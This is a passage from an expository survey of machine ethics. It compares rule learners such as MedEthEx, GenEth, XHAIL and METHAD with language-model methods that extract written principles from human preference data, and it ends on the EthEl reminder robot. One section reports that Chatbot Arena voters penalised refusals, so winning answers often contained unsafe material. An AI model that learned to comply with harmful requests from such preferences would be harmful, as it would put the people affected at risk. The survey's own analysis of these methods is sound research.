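In Anderson and colleagues' 2021 interview, Alkis Gounaris and George Kosteletos ask whether any finite set of principles would let a machine recognise what is ethically relevant in every situation. Michael Anderson replies that people have the same problem, and that agents with finite abilities will make mistakes and, he hopes, learn from them. He also thinks the set of relevant features is probably not infinite. Utilitarians might need only one, net good, he says, although a finer division makes the reasoning easier to follow.

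The comparison with people is fair, but people can correct themselves faster. A passenger who notices that the driver is drunk can act immediately, while a car with GenEth's rule cannot act until an ethicist has entered a case that shows the need for a new feature, somebody has scored the older cases for that feature, and the program has learned a new rule.

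## Other ways to get rules from verdicts

Other researchers have used different learning methods from the Andersons'. The choice between them depends on how many cases a method needs, whether it can handle conflicting verdicts, and what it produces that a person can read.

### Filling in a code of ethics

Companies often give customer-service staff a code that requires honesty or confidentiality without specifying which answers would violate it. In *Learning Answer Set Programming Rules For Ethical Machines*, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi write the clear parts of such a code as logical rules (for example, it is unethical to give a customer incorrect information) and learn the missing detail from judged answers.

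One group of researchers uses answer set programming, a kind of logic programming in which each solution is a consistent set of facts. Its rules can include "unless something shows otherwise" conditions, so the program may withdraw a conclusion when it receives a new fact. The researchers chose it because ethical rules usually allow exceptions.

In their main example, a customer asks about a product and the employee replies that it is environmentally friendly, which is irrelevant to what the customer wants to know. They regard this as manipulative and therefore dishonest. Their learner, an ILP program called XHAIL, receives five answers, of which three are unethical and two are acceptable. It also receives facts about which answers are sensitive slogans and which are relevant. It then does the following:

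1. It lists the conclusions it has to explain, namely that three of the answers are unethical.
2. For each of these answers, it collects every permitted condition that is true of it. All three answers are sensitive slogans, and all three are irrelevant.
3. It replaces the particular answers with a variable, V, and deletes as many conditions as it can while still covering the unethical answers and excluding the acceptable ones.

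The published result is:

`unethical(V) ← sensitiveSlogan(V), not relevant(V), answer(V)`

In other words, an answer is unethical if it is a sensitive slogan and is not relevant.

This is a sensible rule, but the five examples do not justify both of its conditions. Every unethical answer is an irrelevant slogan, and the acceptable answers are neither irrelevant nor slogans. A ban on all sensitive slogans would therefore fit equally well, as would a ban on all irrelevant answers. XHAIL is biased toward rules with fewer conditions, so it should have returned one of these worse rules. To justify both conditions, the trainer would need to add an acceptable slogan, such as a reply to a customer who had asked about the environment, and a harmless irrelevant remark.

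XHAIL learned three rules from this case and two others. One makes it unethical to pass on unfavourable information about a competitor, even if it is true. That is debatable, since a customer choosing between two products would want to know that one contains substandard materials. Another rule is meant to stop employees from giving one client's information to another without authorisation. As printed, its conclusion is about giving clients information about themselves, presumably because somebody mixed up two variables. The mistake is easy to find because the rule is only one line long.

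XHAIL took 1.7 seconds to learn the slogan rule and 9.4 seconds to learn all three rules. Most of the increase came from its final search for a short rule, which went from 0.06 seconds to 8.8. Dyoub and colleagues acknowledge that XHAIL scales poorly and has to relearn everything when a new case arrives.

In *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019) use ILED, which revises its existing rule one case at a time. They illustrate this with sales claims.

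| Case | Recorded facts | Verdict | Revised rule: an answer is unethical if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The seller calls a product a healthy way to lose weight | There is no supporting evidence | Unethical | It is an answer at all |
| 2. Another claim | There is supporting evidence | Acceptable | It lacks supporting evidence |
| 3. The seller tells the customer that people get fat without the product | It exploits emotions and spreads a false belief | Unethical | (No change) |
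| 4. Another claim | It exploits emotions but spreads no false belief | Acceptable | It lacks supporting evidence or spreads a false belief |

The first rule condemns everything, and the program corrects it after the second case. The later steps are harder to follow because nobody recorded whether the claim in case 3 had supporting evidence. The old rule covers that case only if the program treats a missing record as a lack of evidence. But case 4 has no record of evidence either, so under the same assumption the revised rule would condemn an answer that the trainer accepted.

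*A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues* (Dyoub, Letteri and colleagues, 2021) describes a prototype that uses the slogan rule to monitor customer-service chats. When a chatbot replies that a product is environmentally friendly, the monitor has no information about relevance, so it assumes the reply is irrelevant and flags it. If somebody then records that the reply is relevant, the monitor removes the flag. This default is reasonable for a system that only sends alerts. If no rule applies, a human expert labels the case and ILED learns a new rule. The paper reports tests on only a very small set of examples.

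Dyoub and colleagues doubt that anyone can grade ethical duties from −2 to 2, and their yes-or-no facts avoid the need to. Somebody still has to decide what counts as "sensitive" or "relevant", and the rule does not show how they decided. Yes-or-no facts also do not distinguish a slight fault from a serious one. Dyoub and colleagues wrongly describe MedEthEx as adding up weighted duties.

Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, return to using degrees. In their fuzzy rules, a statement such as "the risk is high" can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. Human experts write these rules by hand, although the design would allow them to be learned from data. Dyoub and Lisi also describe a formal check for missing, contradictory, circular and redundant rules. Checking for contradictions would be useful for the Andersons' principles too,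 since in some cases those principles rank each of two actions above the other.

### METHAD

MedEthEx handles one dilemma, whereas METHAD is meant to advise on many kinds of dilemma in hospitals. Meier, Hein and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich, who published METHAD in 2022, describe it as a fuzzy cognitive map, a network of named concepts joined by weighted connections.

The user enters up to twenty values, such as the patient's age, the risks of the treatment and the patient's capacity to decide. These feed into three of the biomedical principles: beneficence, nonmaleficence and autonomy. In each round, the program adds up the weighted influences on each concept, converts the total to a number between 0 and 1 and passes it on to the concepts it affects. When the numbers settle, the program gives a recommendation from 0 (strongly against the treatment) to 1 (strongly in favour).

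Ethicists helped decide which concepts to include and which to connect. The computer then learned the weights of the 54 connections. It started with random sets of weights, kept those whose recommendations came closest to the ethicists' verdicts, combined them, made occasional random changes and repeated the process.

The team took 69 cases from published collections, including cases on abortion, consent by minors, refused treatment and requests for futile treatment. Where a book gave no solution, the team's ethicists supplied the verdict they thought a clinical ethics committee would reach. The team trained METHAD on two-thirds of the cases and tested it on the rest, repeating this for three different divisions of the cases. When any output of at least 0.5 was counted as approval, METHAD's verdicts matched the ethicists' on 92 percent of the training cases and 75 percent of the test cases.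 Meier (2026), in *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas*, considers this accuracy good for a pilot study but far too low for clinical use.

METHAD did worst on cases in which competent patients refused very beneficial treatment, which MedEthEx gets right. METHAD's support for treating these patients anyway was 0.3 to 0.6 too high. In most of the training cases with a large benefit and little risk, the patient wanted the treatment, so the program had few examples of autonomy overriding benefit. The team added variations of cases in which autonomy was decisive. MedEthEx needed only the antibiotic case to learn that autonomy can override benefit, because a threshold on autonomy can settle a case by itself, whereas in a weighted network autonomy has to outweigh all the opposing factors combined.

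The weights do have an advantage when verdicts conflict. METHAD looks for the best overall fit, so two inconsistent verdicts only make the fit worse, whereas the Andersons' program would find no rule at all. But METHAD may also hide a conflict that would have shown an ethicist that a feature was missing.

### What the commentators objected to

METHAD's website lists 26 responses to the project. In *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*, Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022) think METHAD could make committees more transparent. If a committee rejects METHAD's advice, it can point to the weight it disputes and explain why.

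Demaree-Cotton and colleagues are less hopeful about METHAD's accuracy. A program can become better than radiologists at finding lung cancer because later diagnoses show which early scans the radiologists misread. METHAD has only the ethicists' verdicts to learn from, so at best it can match them. Its training cases are also fairly easy, and a trade-off that is right in an easy case may be wrong in a hard one, such as whether to give a child months of painful intensive care for a tiny chance of an acceptable life. Both points apply equally to MedEthEx and GenEth. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues suggest combining verdicts from many committees, which might reduce the errors of any single one, or training on large numbers of ordinary people's judgments about simple cases.

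Coin and Dubljević (2022), in *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, object that many of METHAD's inputs are subjective, so two users could get different advice about the same patient. They also think that METHAD is biased towards intervention because it has no neutral midpoint. An output of exactly 0.5 must be rare, so counting it as approval can hardly matter, but converting 0.51 into "treat" hides how close the case was. A range of outputs that mean "undecided" would fix this. Their more serious objection is that METHAD counts outcomes twice by scoring benefits and harms separately. MedEthEx's chemotherapy case has a similar problem, where one loss appears under both duties.

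METHAD's designers left out justice because people disagree about how to distribute medical resources. In *Automating Justice* (2022), Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues consider any such system unethical if it omits justice. That seems too strong for a tool that advises on a single patient and leaves questions of cost to its user. But nine of METHAD's 69 cases are about futile treatment, and disputes over futile treatment often involve the needs of other patients.

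### Decision trees

A decision tree is a chart of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a verdict. Small trees are easy to read. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, prefer ILP because it can learn relations between things, such as one client not being authorised to hear about another. Ordinary trees test only one feature at a time.

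This is a good reason to use ILP for customer service, but it does not apply to the Andersons' work, because their clauses also test one feature at a time and they think that ethical principles do not need relations. Their four medical cases suggest a better reason to use ILP.

A standard tree learner repeatedly splits the examples using the question that best separates the positive ones from the negative ones. With MedEthEx's eight examples, several questions are equally good at almost every step. One way of breaking these ties produces a tree that gives the same answers as MedEthEx's rule in all 18 cases. If the learner breaks one late tie differently, by testing whether the benefit differential is above 0 instead of whether the autonomy differential is negative, the new tree still fits all eight examples. But when a refusal is not fully autonomous and neither harm nor benefit is at stake,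 it ranks each of the two actions above the other. It also favours trying again when there is no benefit to gain, but not when there is some.

MedEthEx cannot make the second mistake because its clauses contain only minimums. This is a weaker argument against trees now that some software lets designers fix the direction in which each feature counts. Trees also tolerate conflicting verdicts, because a branch can use the majority verdict, and newer ILP systems can accept a few errors.

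### Rules extracted from an opaque model

Another option is to train an opaque model and then fit a simple rule or tree to its answers. Dyoub and colleagues warn that such approximations are often unfaithful to the original model. The Andersons' main objection to opaque systems is that nobody can guarantee how they will behave. That objection still applies if the machine acts on the model's output and the extracted rule serves only as an explanation.

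If a rule extracted from a model matches it in every case that matters, the designers can use the rule and discard the model. Otherwise, the rule does not accurately describe the model making the decisions. Extraction is useful when the two match, because the model can label as many new cases as the rule learner needs. But those labels contain the model's errors, so ethicists would have to check the finished rule as they would any other.

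The Andersons' practical reason for avoiding this route was the shortage of judged cases. That reason is weaker now that language models have learned a great deal of moral opinion from text. Researchers can even ask such a model to write the principles. But Meier points out that the reasons a chatbot gives for an answer may not be the ones that produced it.

### Learning from cases without a rule

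Some systems learn from cases and never produce a principle. Guarini's network, for example, gives only verdicts.

Bruce McLaren's program SIROCCO, designed for engineering ethics, leaves the verdict to its user. Given a new case, it finds similar cases that a professional society's ethics board has already decided, along with the parts of the society's code that are likely to apply. This could be more useful than a rule where experts disagree, because the user can read how the board reasoned and decide whether the new case is different. But a list of precedents is not enough for an autonomous machine, which needs a decision.

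### Choosing a learner

| Learner | Cases in the published example | Conflicting verdicts | What a person can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedEthEx and GenEth | 4 and 6 | Must be resolved by an ethicist | Clauses with thresholds |
| XHAIL, as used by Dyoub and colleagues | 5 for one rule | Not allowed | If-then rules with exceptions |
| Decision tree | 4 (the medical cases above) | Settled by majority | A chart of questions |
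| METHAD | 69 | Absorbed into the weights | Named concepts and 54 weights |
| Rules extracted from an opaque model | As many as the model needs | Absorbed by the model | An approximation of the model |
| Guarini's network | 59 | Absorbed into the weights | Verdicts |
| SIROCCO | A library of past decisions | Left to the user | Precedents and parts of a code |

The Andersons' learner is a good choice for a single type of dilemma with a few agreed cases, and the effort of resolving conflicts is part of its value. If an organisation already has a written code, Dyoub and colleagues' method lets it keep the clear parts and learn only the rest. METHAD covers more kinds of case, but it gives weights instead of a rule.

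Meier would like a tool that gives both a definite numerical judgment and a justification in words. One approach is to combine a language model with a rule learner. In all of these systems somebody has to turn a story into facts or numbers, and the 2021 chat monitor could translate only simple sentences. A language model could do much of this translation, and the rule learner would still produce a rule that people can read. But the model would then be classifying remarks as "sensitive slogans" or refusals as "fully autonomous", and people could not tell from the rule how it did so. A person could check those facts before the rule uses them, as GenEth's ethicist does, but there may not be time for this when a machine acts on its own.

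## Extracting written principles with language models

MedEthEx, GenEth and METHAD can only learn from cases that a person has already turned into numbers, but a language model can read the cases as written. Principle extraction uses a language model to read people's recorded choices and write principles in ordinary language that account for them.

Most of the records come from chatbot development, where people read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers collect thousands of these choices to train and rank their models. Each choice has the same form as one of the Andersons' positive cases, a pair with the preferred option listed first. But most of the people choosing are ordinary users or paid annotators, and many of their choices concern style or usefulness rather than ethics.

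### Inverse Constitutional AI

In Constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic, people write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model uses the list to judge answers during training. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, go the other way. They start with the choices and look for a constitution that would produce them. Formally, they want the list *c* of at most *n* principles that maximises

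agreement(*p*ₒ, *p*_M(*c*))

where *p*ₒ stands for the original choices and *p*_M(*c*) for the choices that a language model M makes when it has the list. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two match.

Their program searches for a good list in five steps:

1. Propose principles. For each pair, a language model sees which answer the person chose and suggests rules, of ten words or fewer, that might explain the choice. Each rule begins "Select the response that".
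2. Cluster them. Another model converts each rule into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the program groups rules with similar embeddings.
3. Remove duplicates. The program keeps one rule, picked at random, from each group.
4. Test each rule on the data. The language model applies every remaining rule to every pair and records whether it favours one answer, the other or neither. The program compares these votes with what people chose.
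5. Keep the best. The program drops rules that apply to fewer than 10 percent of the pairs, ranks the others by correct votes minus incorrect ones, and keeps the top few, usually five.

To check the result, the researchers give a language model the list of rules and some pairs of answers, without the original choices. They ask it to choose an answer from each pair by following the rules where they apply and picking at random otherwise.

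A principle here only has to be right more often than wrong, unlike an ILP rule. This looser requirement suits data in which people disagree with one another and sometimes contradict themselves.

Findeis and colleagues first used three datasets of 30 pairs each, built from rules they had chosen. One set followed rules on which a language model should have no opinion, such as preferring cats to dogs. In the second, the preferred answers were truthful, helpful and polite, and in the third they were the opposite. The researchers then used AlpacaEval, which has 648 pairs, each judged by four people. The program learned from 65 of these pairs and predicted the majority's choice in 65 others. They also repeated this with every choice reversed.

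The table shows how often the predictions matched the recorded choices. The last column is for a reward model, a small neural network that learns to predict choices directly and gives no reasons.

| Data | Language model | Without a list | With the extracted list | Trained reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up: no opinion | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38% | 87% | 100% |
| Made-up: truthful, helpful, polite | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 92% | 100% |
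| Made-up: the opposite | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 84% | 100% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4o | 73% | 68% | 69% |
| AlpacaEval, reversed | GPT-4o | 27% | 66% | 38% |

The results on the made-up data are weak evidence of how the principles would work on new cases, because the researchers tested each list on the same pairs that had produced it. For AlpacaEval they used unseen pairs. On the ordinary data, GPT-4o predicted people's choices slightly better without the list, because it had already absorbed similar preferences in training.

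When the researchers skipped testing the rules (steps 4 and 5) and picked them at random, accuracy on the reversed AlpacaEval data fell from 66 to 41 percent.

The written lists also reveal what looks like a mistake in the made-up data. Findeis and colleagues describe one of their rules as a preference for green over blue, but two of the five principles in the best extracted list favour blue. That list reproduced 29 of the 30 choices, so the choices in the data probably favoured blue.

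### When the data carry a bias

Every choice in the reversed AlpacaEval data goes against the majority, so the data have a known and extreme bias. This bias was plain in the extracted lists. The principles in the best list favoured answers with "incorrect or nonsensical logic" and "simpler, less engaging language", so anyone reading them would know that the data are unsuitable for training a chatbot.

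The five principles may not explain the 66 percent, since many of the pairs presumably had nothing to do with nonsensical logic. Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few perverse principles may bring out an "opposite persona" in the model, which then rejects what it would normally prefer even in pairs that no principle covers. GPT-4o would have scored 72 percent if it had ignored the principles and reversed its usual choices. GPT-3.5 Turbo reached only 39 percent with the same lists.

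Real data have milder biases. People who compare chatbot answers are known to favour long ones and ones with lists. To look for such biases, the researchers generated 400 candidate principles from 1,000 pairs, picked out the suspicious ones by hand, and tested them on about 13,000 pairs from AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. Chatbot Arena is a website whose visitors compare two models. In PRISM, 1,396 people from diverse backgrounds discussed contentious topics with 21 models.

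| Select the response that... | AlpacaEval | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| is overly lengthy and lacks brevity | 52% (of 80%) | 57% (of 97%) | 58% (of 97%) |
| provides a numbered list format | 73% (of 12%) | 62% (of 46%) | 72% (of 18%) |
| emphasizes neutrality over providing information | 50% (of 2%) | 41% (of 10%) | 58% (of 46%) |

Each cell gives the share of correct votes and, in brackets, the share of pairs to which the principle applied. The preference for length is weak but applies to nearly every pair, while the preference for numbered lists is strong but applies to fewer. A developer who sees this can delete a principle or rebalance the data, which is much harder with a reward model's millions of weights.

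The wording of such a principle should be read with care, though. In three of the six runs on the ordinary AlpacaEval data, the list favoured verbose or redundant answers, and the best-scoring list began with "includes redundant information". Few people want redundancy, but one of the two prompts in step 1 tells the model that the annotator was looking for bad answers, so the model may have written "redundant" where "thorough" would have fitted the same choices. A very similar principle applied to only 7 percent of all 648 pairs and was right in 45 percent of those.

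### Finding the features before naming them

A language model that looks at one pair at a time can only suggest reasons it happens to detect. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses a different kind of program to find the features, then a language model to name them.

The researchers embed both answers in a pair and subtract one embedding from the other to represent how the answers differ. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds its input from a few active units, to describe these differences with 32 features, about four of which are active for any one pair. Neither step uses the human choices.

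Next, a language model looks at five pairs of answers in which a feature is strong and writes a short description of it, such as "uses emojis". Another model, given only that description, marks which answer in each of 300 new pairs has more of the feature. If its marks do not reliably match the feature, the researchers discard the description.

Finally they ask whether people like the feature. For each one they fit the equation

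Pr(first answer chosen) = σ(α + β*z* + γℓ)

where *z* measures how much more of the feature the first answer has, ℓ is the difference in length, and σ converts any number into a probability. A positive β means that people tend to choose answers with the feature, even when length is held constant. GenEth also infers from verdicts whether a feature counts for or against an action, but an ethicist has to supply the feature.

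Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets this way. Their features predicted people's choices with an average score of 0.67, against 0.77 for a reward model, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They also compared the features with some annotators' written explanations, which the program had not used. The explanation matched at least one active feature in 60 percent of 5,000 pairs, compared with 33 percent for four inactive features picked at random.

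In Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and in the pairs where this feature was strongest, the winning answer often contained unsafe material. In another dataset, HH-RLHF, people preferred refusals of violent or illegal requests, so a developer who combined the two datasets would train on contradictory preferences.

The researchers reversed the 1,000 Arena choices in which the refusal feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the edited data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 9 to 46 percent (guessing would give 25), and its other scores hardly changed. They report that Inverse Constitutional AI missed this preference and found far fewer statistically significant preferences overall. That is a good reason to find features systematically. However, a language model still writes the final descriptions, and the researchers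 acknowledge that these rarely capture everything a feature responds to.

### Starting from reasons and expert comments

An annotator's choice between two answers, recorded without a reason, can support several unrelated principles. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both answers politely ask what this means, and the annotator preferred the longer one. The annotator's written reason was that the shorter answer seemed snarky, because it asked the user to rephrase the question in English. Without that reason, it would be natural to conclude that the annotator wanted more detail.

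Bell and colleagues therefore extract some of their principles from annotators' reasons and others from people's general statements about how AI should behave. They group similar principles, as Findeis and colleagues do, but then have a language model summarise the most central ones in each group instead of keeping one at random. Survey participants preferred the resulting constitution to one from Inverse Constitutional AI, both for their own use and for governing AI generally, and thought it more morally grounded. Models trained on the two constitutions scored about the same on standard benchmarks. The general statements also cover behaviour that choices tend to miss. If today's chatbots rarely produce vile answers, few recorded choices will involve one, and those choices will not yield a principle against them.

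The Andersons' ethicist also supplies reasons, by recording which duties are at stake and how strongly. Other recent work collects experts' reasons in their own words. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) learns from the comments that reviewers attach to particular passages of a draft. A language model turns the comments into a rubric, which is a list of criteria. Each criterion states when it applies, what to say and how it differs from neighbouring criteria, and includes some examples. The model then uses the rubric to predict the comments on each passage, compares its predictions with the real comments, and rewrites the criteria that failed. This resembles how GenEth relearns when a new case arrives, except that the program does the revising.

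A model scored the predicted comments from 0 to 10 on nine tasks. The average was 2.9 without a rubric, 4.0 with access to three similar past comments, and 4.9 with the refined rubric. Most of the gain came from tasks in which a language model had written the comments from an existing rubric. In six of these, the average rose from 1.4 to 4.2. In the two tasks with real reviewers, the rubric raised the score from 3.0 to 3.4 for research proposals and from 8.0 to 8.7 for essays. A rubric is easier to recover from comments that were based on one. Real reviewers may not have fixed criteria, or may apply them unevenly.

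According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots. *Health-SCORE* (2026) describes how to condense such criteria into a short reusable set. Its developers test models against the physicians' original criteria rather than the condensed ones, so that the method isn't graded by its own output. According to *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026), a program called OpenRubrics generates criteria from preferred and rejected answers, then filters them for consistency with those preferences.

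These are the closest successors to the Andersons' approach, but none of them starts from ethicists' verdicts on dilemmas. It would be simple to run Inverse Constitutional AI on MedEthEx's four cases, but a success would be hard to interpret. A language model is trained on a lot of medical ethics and might produce a sensible principle about refused treatment without using the verdicts.

### One principle, several readings

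Two models may apply the same extracted principle differently. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* that "minimize harm" could mean only physical harm or also include emotional and reputational harm.

Suppose a user asks whether a first novel is ready to send to publishers. One answer lists the book's weaknesses bluntly, and the other praises it warmly. Three models could reasonably reach three different results:

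| What the model counts as harm | Result |
|---|---|
| Physical injury | The principle does not apply |
| Hurt feelings as well | It favours the praise |
| Damage to the author's reputation as well, which weighs more than hurt feelings | It favours the blunt answer |

In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) had six language models apply the same 60 extracted principles to pairs of answers. Two models agreed 83 percent of the time on whether a principle applied. When both marked it as applicable, they agreed 72 percent of the time on which answer it favoured; chance agreement would be 50 percent. When one model applied the same principles twice, the two figures were 87 and 81 percent.

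Part of the gap comes from the weakest model, GPT-5.4-nano, which agreed with each of the others on only 65 to 67 percent of votes. Without it, the average agreement between models is about 75 percent, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3.1 agreed with each other 80 percent of the time. So some models agree with each other on these principles almost as often as one model agrees with itself. But even a single model gives conflicting votes about one time in five, while a threshold in an ILP clause always gives the same result for the same case.

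He and colleagues found more disagreement. They took 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution and asked five models whether chatbot replies in real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, one about equality and discrimination and the other about wanting only what benefits humanity, this happened in more than 85 percent. If each model had decided by coin toss, it would have happened in about 94 percent.

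These figures are probably too pessimistic for extracted principles. They count a conversation as a disagreement if even one of five models dissents, which is a strict test. If each model independently gave the usual answer 87 percent of the time, all five would agree in only half of the conversations. The researchers also turned comparative rules into absolute ones. Anthropic's rules compare two replies to see which does better on equality, while the reworded rule requires each reply to recognise a right to equality. A reply about spreadsheet formulas doesn't mention equality, and a model could treat that as either compliance or a violation.

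Telling the models how to read a rule, for example narrowly or according to its purpose, reduced the disagreement, more for some rules than for others. Rewriting the rule is another option, but not every fault is in the wording. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested OpenAI's published specification for its models and found places where its principles contradict each other, as well as places where they are open to interpretation.

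*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) recommends supplementing written principles with human decisions on a varied set of cases. This is sensible, but it partly returns to precedents of the kind that SIROCCO retrieves, since a principle that needs its cases to be understood has not fully replaced them.

### Compared with inductive logic programming

Principle extraction doesn't need a fixed set of features. A language model can propose any consideration it can put into words, without waiting for two cases to conflict, but nothing filters out irrelevant considerations. One list from Clifford and colleagues included a preference for "more specific hashtags", and another included avoiding any mention of previous recipe failures. An ethicist would not have entered these as duties. The Andersons picked their features by hand, which limits what their programs can learn but is one reason the results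 look like moral principles.

The principles are easy to read but vague. Clifford and colleagues improved the original method with ICAI+, which discards weak principles early and has a model rewrite middling ones based on where they succeeded and failed. A typical result favours the most correct and complete information "unless excessive detail obscures accuracy". This is better than the principle about hashtags, but a reader still cannot tell how much detail is excessive. *ExecRubrics* (2026) makes the same criticism of criteria such as "does not overstate certainty", which need a further judge to decide whether an answer meets them.

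MedEthEx's rule also has vague terms, such as "some harm", but a person assigns the harm a number in each case, so a colleague can see the number and dispute it. Once the number is assigned, the clauses give the same answer every time.

The most serious difference is that an opaque model both writes the principles and interprets them. In the original method, the same model may propose a principle, vote on it and apply the final list. Clifford and colleagues argue that a list of principles is not yet a decision rule, because it does not settle which principle takes priority when several conflict. The model resolves these conflicts in a way that people cannot inspect.

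They tested how much this matters by replacing the model with open rules for combining the votes. The simplest was a majority vote, in which each principle counts once. With the original method's principles, majority voting matched the language model's choices only 73 percent of the time and predicted people's choices less accurately, at 61 percent against the model's 65. With ICAI+ principles, the two methods agreed 78 percent of the time and were almost equally accurate, at 65 and 66 percent. So with good enough principles, a developer can make the combining step fully visible with little loss of accuracy.

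Small decision trees did slightly worse because they have to rely on a few principles and ignore the rest. Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree needs at least 2^((*d*−1)/2) leaves to exactly reproduce a majority vote among *d* principles (with *d* odd). For 29 principles that is 16,384 leaves, too many for a person to read.

Majority voting still relies on a language model's votes, but researchers can test how far to trust them where experts have written or judged the criteria. *Health-SCORE* reports that, on more than 60,000 examples from HealthBench, GPT-4.1 matched or beat the average physician's agreement with other physicians in five of seven subject areas. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study in which the best of five model judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and concludes that a judge should be validated separately for each criterion. The same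 advice would apply to ethical features, since a model might be good at detecting harm but poor at judging whether a refusal is fully autonomous.

### What a good prediction score leaves open

A list of principles can predict people's choices well without being the principles they followed. Clifford and colleagues had two models extract principles from the same PRISM data. DeepSeek's list favoured understanding the user's concern and attending to relationships, while GPT-4o-mini's favoured inviting the user to elaborate and giving practical advice about cash flow. The lists predicted unseen choices almost equally well, at 65.7 and 66.0 percent, so the annotators may have held one set of principles, some of each, or neither.

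A principle can also predict choices because it correlates with the real reason for them. In one of Movva and colleagues' datasets, mentioning environmental sustainability cut an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. Three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves at the political centre or left, so hostility to the environment is an unlikely explanation. The researchers examined the pairs of answers and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to what the users had asked. But a model that learned "avoid sustainability" from these data would avoid the topic even when users asked about it.

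Findeis and colleagues accept that their method shows correlation and not cause, and their program prints a warning about this with every constitution. Other methods can give better evidence about what people think. Bell and colleagues asked for reasons, although people do not always describe their own reasons accurately. A researcher could also change only the feature that a principle mentions and see whether the choice changes, or show people the principle and ask whether they accept what it implies in new cases.

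None of this would show that the principle is right. "Select the response that complies with the request" would predict many Chatbot Arena choices, including the ones in which the other answer correctly refused to produce something harmful. A high score would be better evidence if ethicists had made the choices, because there would be more reason to trust them. But it would still show only that the principle agrees with those ethicists about those cases, and a principle can match a set of choices for a bad reason, as "avoid sustainability" did.

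## Reading the rule and tracing its decisions

A written rule lets a reviewer trace a decision to the part of the rule that produced it, and look for faults before anyone relies on the rule. The Andersons' work on reminder robots shows how far decisions can be traced, and their driving rule contains a fault that anyone can find by working through it on paper.

### From a decision to a clause to a case

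The Andersons justify a decision by identifying the clause that made the chosen action preferable, and then the cases from which the program learned that clause. They describe the second step as support by analogy, meaning that the machine acted as it did because ethicists had agreed about a similar case. Someone who doubts the case can also ask where it came from.

Suppose an automated driving system takes control from a driver who is going far too fast. Taking control does better on keeping to the speed limit and no worse on preventing harm, so the speed clause holds. Among GenEth's six driving cases, that clause covers case 5, in which a driver greatly exceeds the limit for no apparent reason. The justification is that ethicists would stop that driver, and this one is relevantly similar. GenEth stores these links and draws them as a graph connecting each case to its features, its duties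 and the clause that covers it.

The links between clauses and cases have to be right, but the published numbering swaps the clauses for cases 1 and 5. A system that used this numbering would justify stopping the speeding driver by citing case 1, in which the ethicists would leave the driver alone.

Even correct links don't show which cases led to a clause's exceptions. The speed clause, for example, does not apply if taking control would do much worse on preventing harm. This exception comes from case 3, in which the driver is speeding to hospital. Without it, the clause would recommend taking control from that driver. Because the exception excludes case 3, the graph does not connect the case to the clause. To explain an exception, a reviewer has to look for the negative case it excludes.

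The trace can also lead to cases that only loosely resemble the decision under review. The harm clause covers the hospital trip, the bale of hay and the pedestrian. If the system takes control to save a pedestrian, the trace leads to all three, even though the right decision in the hospital case was to leave the driver alone. A reviewer has to work out which precedent is relevant.

### How EthEl decides when to remind

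Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*, a 2010 article by the Andersons, describes the first robot that they equipped with a learned principle. They used a Nao, a small humanoid robot from the French company Aldebaran Robotics. It can walk to a patient, bring a medication, talk to the patient and email an overseer. (This is the EthEl prototype. The Andersons use the same name for a more capable robot that they imagine working in an assisted-living home.)

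The robot balances its duties to prevent harm, do good and respect the patient's autonomy. It calculates a value for each duty from the overseer's estimates and adjusts these values as the hours pass. It reminds the patient once reminding becomes preferable under its principle. It notifies the overseer only when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit.

The overseer's estimates determine the timing. For example, suppose "some" harm or good counts as 1 and "considerable" as 2, the amount at stake grows evenly over eight hours, and the robot uses the thresholds MedEthEx learned. Reminding scores the amount at stake and not reminding scores its negative, so the differential is twice the amount. The harm clause needs a differential of at least 1 and the benefit clause needs at least 3. The autonomy differential is −2, which both clauses allow.

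| Overseer's estimate | Differential after *t* hours | The robot reminds |
|---|---|---|
| Considerable harm after 8 hours | *t*/2 | From 2 hours |
| Some harm after 8 hours | *t*/4 | From 4 hours |
| Considerable good lost after 8 hours | *t*/2 | From 6 hours |
| Some good lost after 8 hours | *t*/4, never more than 2 | Never |

An overseer who reads the rule can see that, for a drug that only does good, the choice between "some" and "considerable" determines whether the robot speaks up after six hours or not at all.

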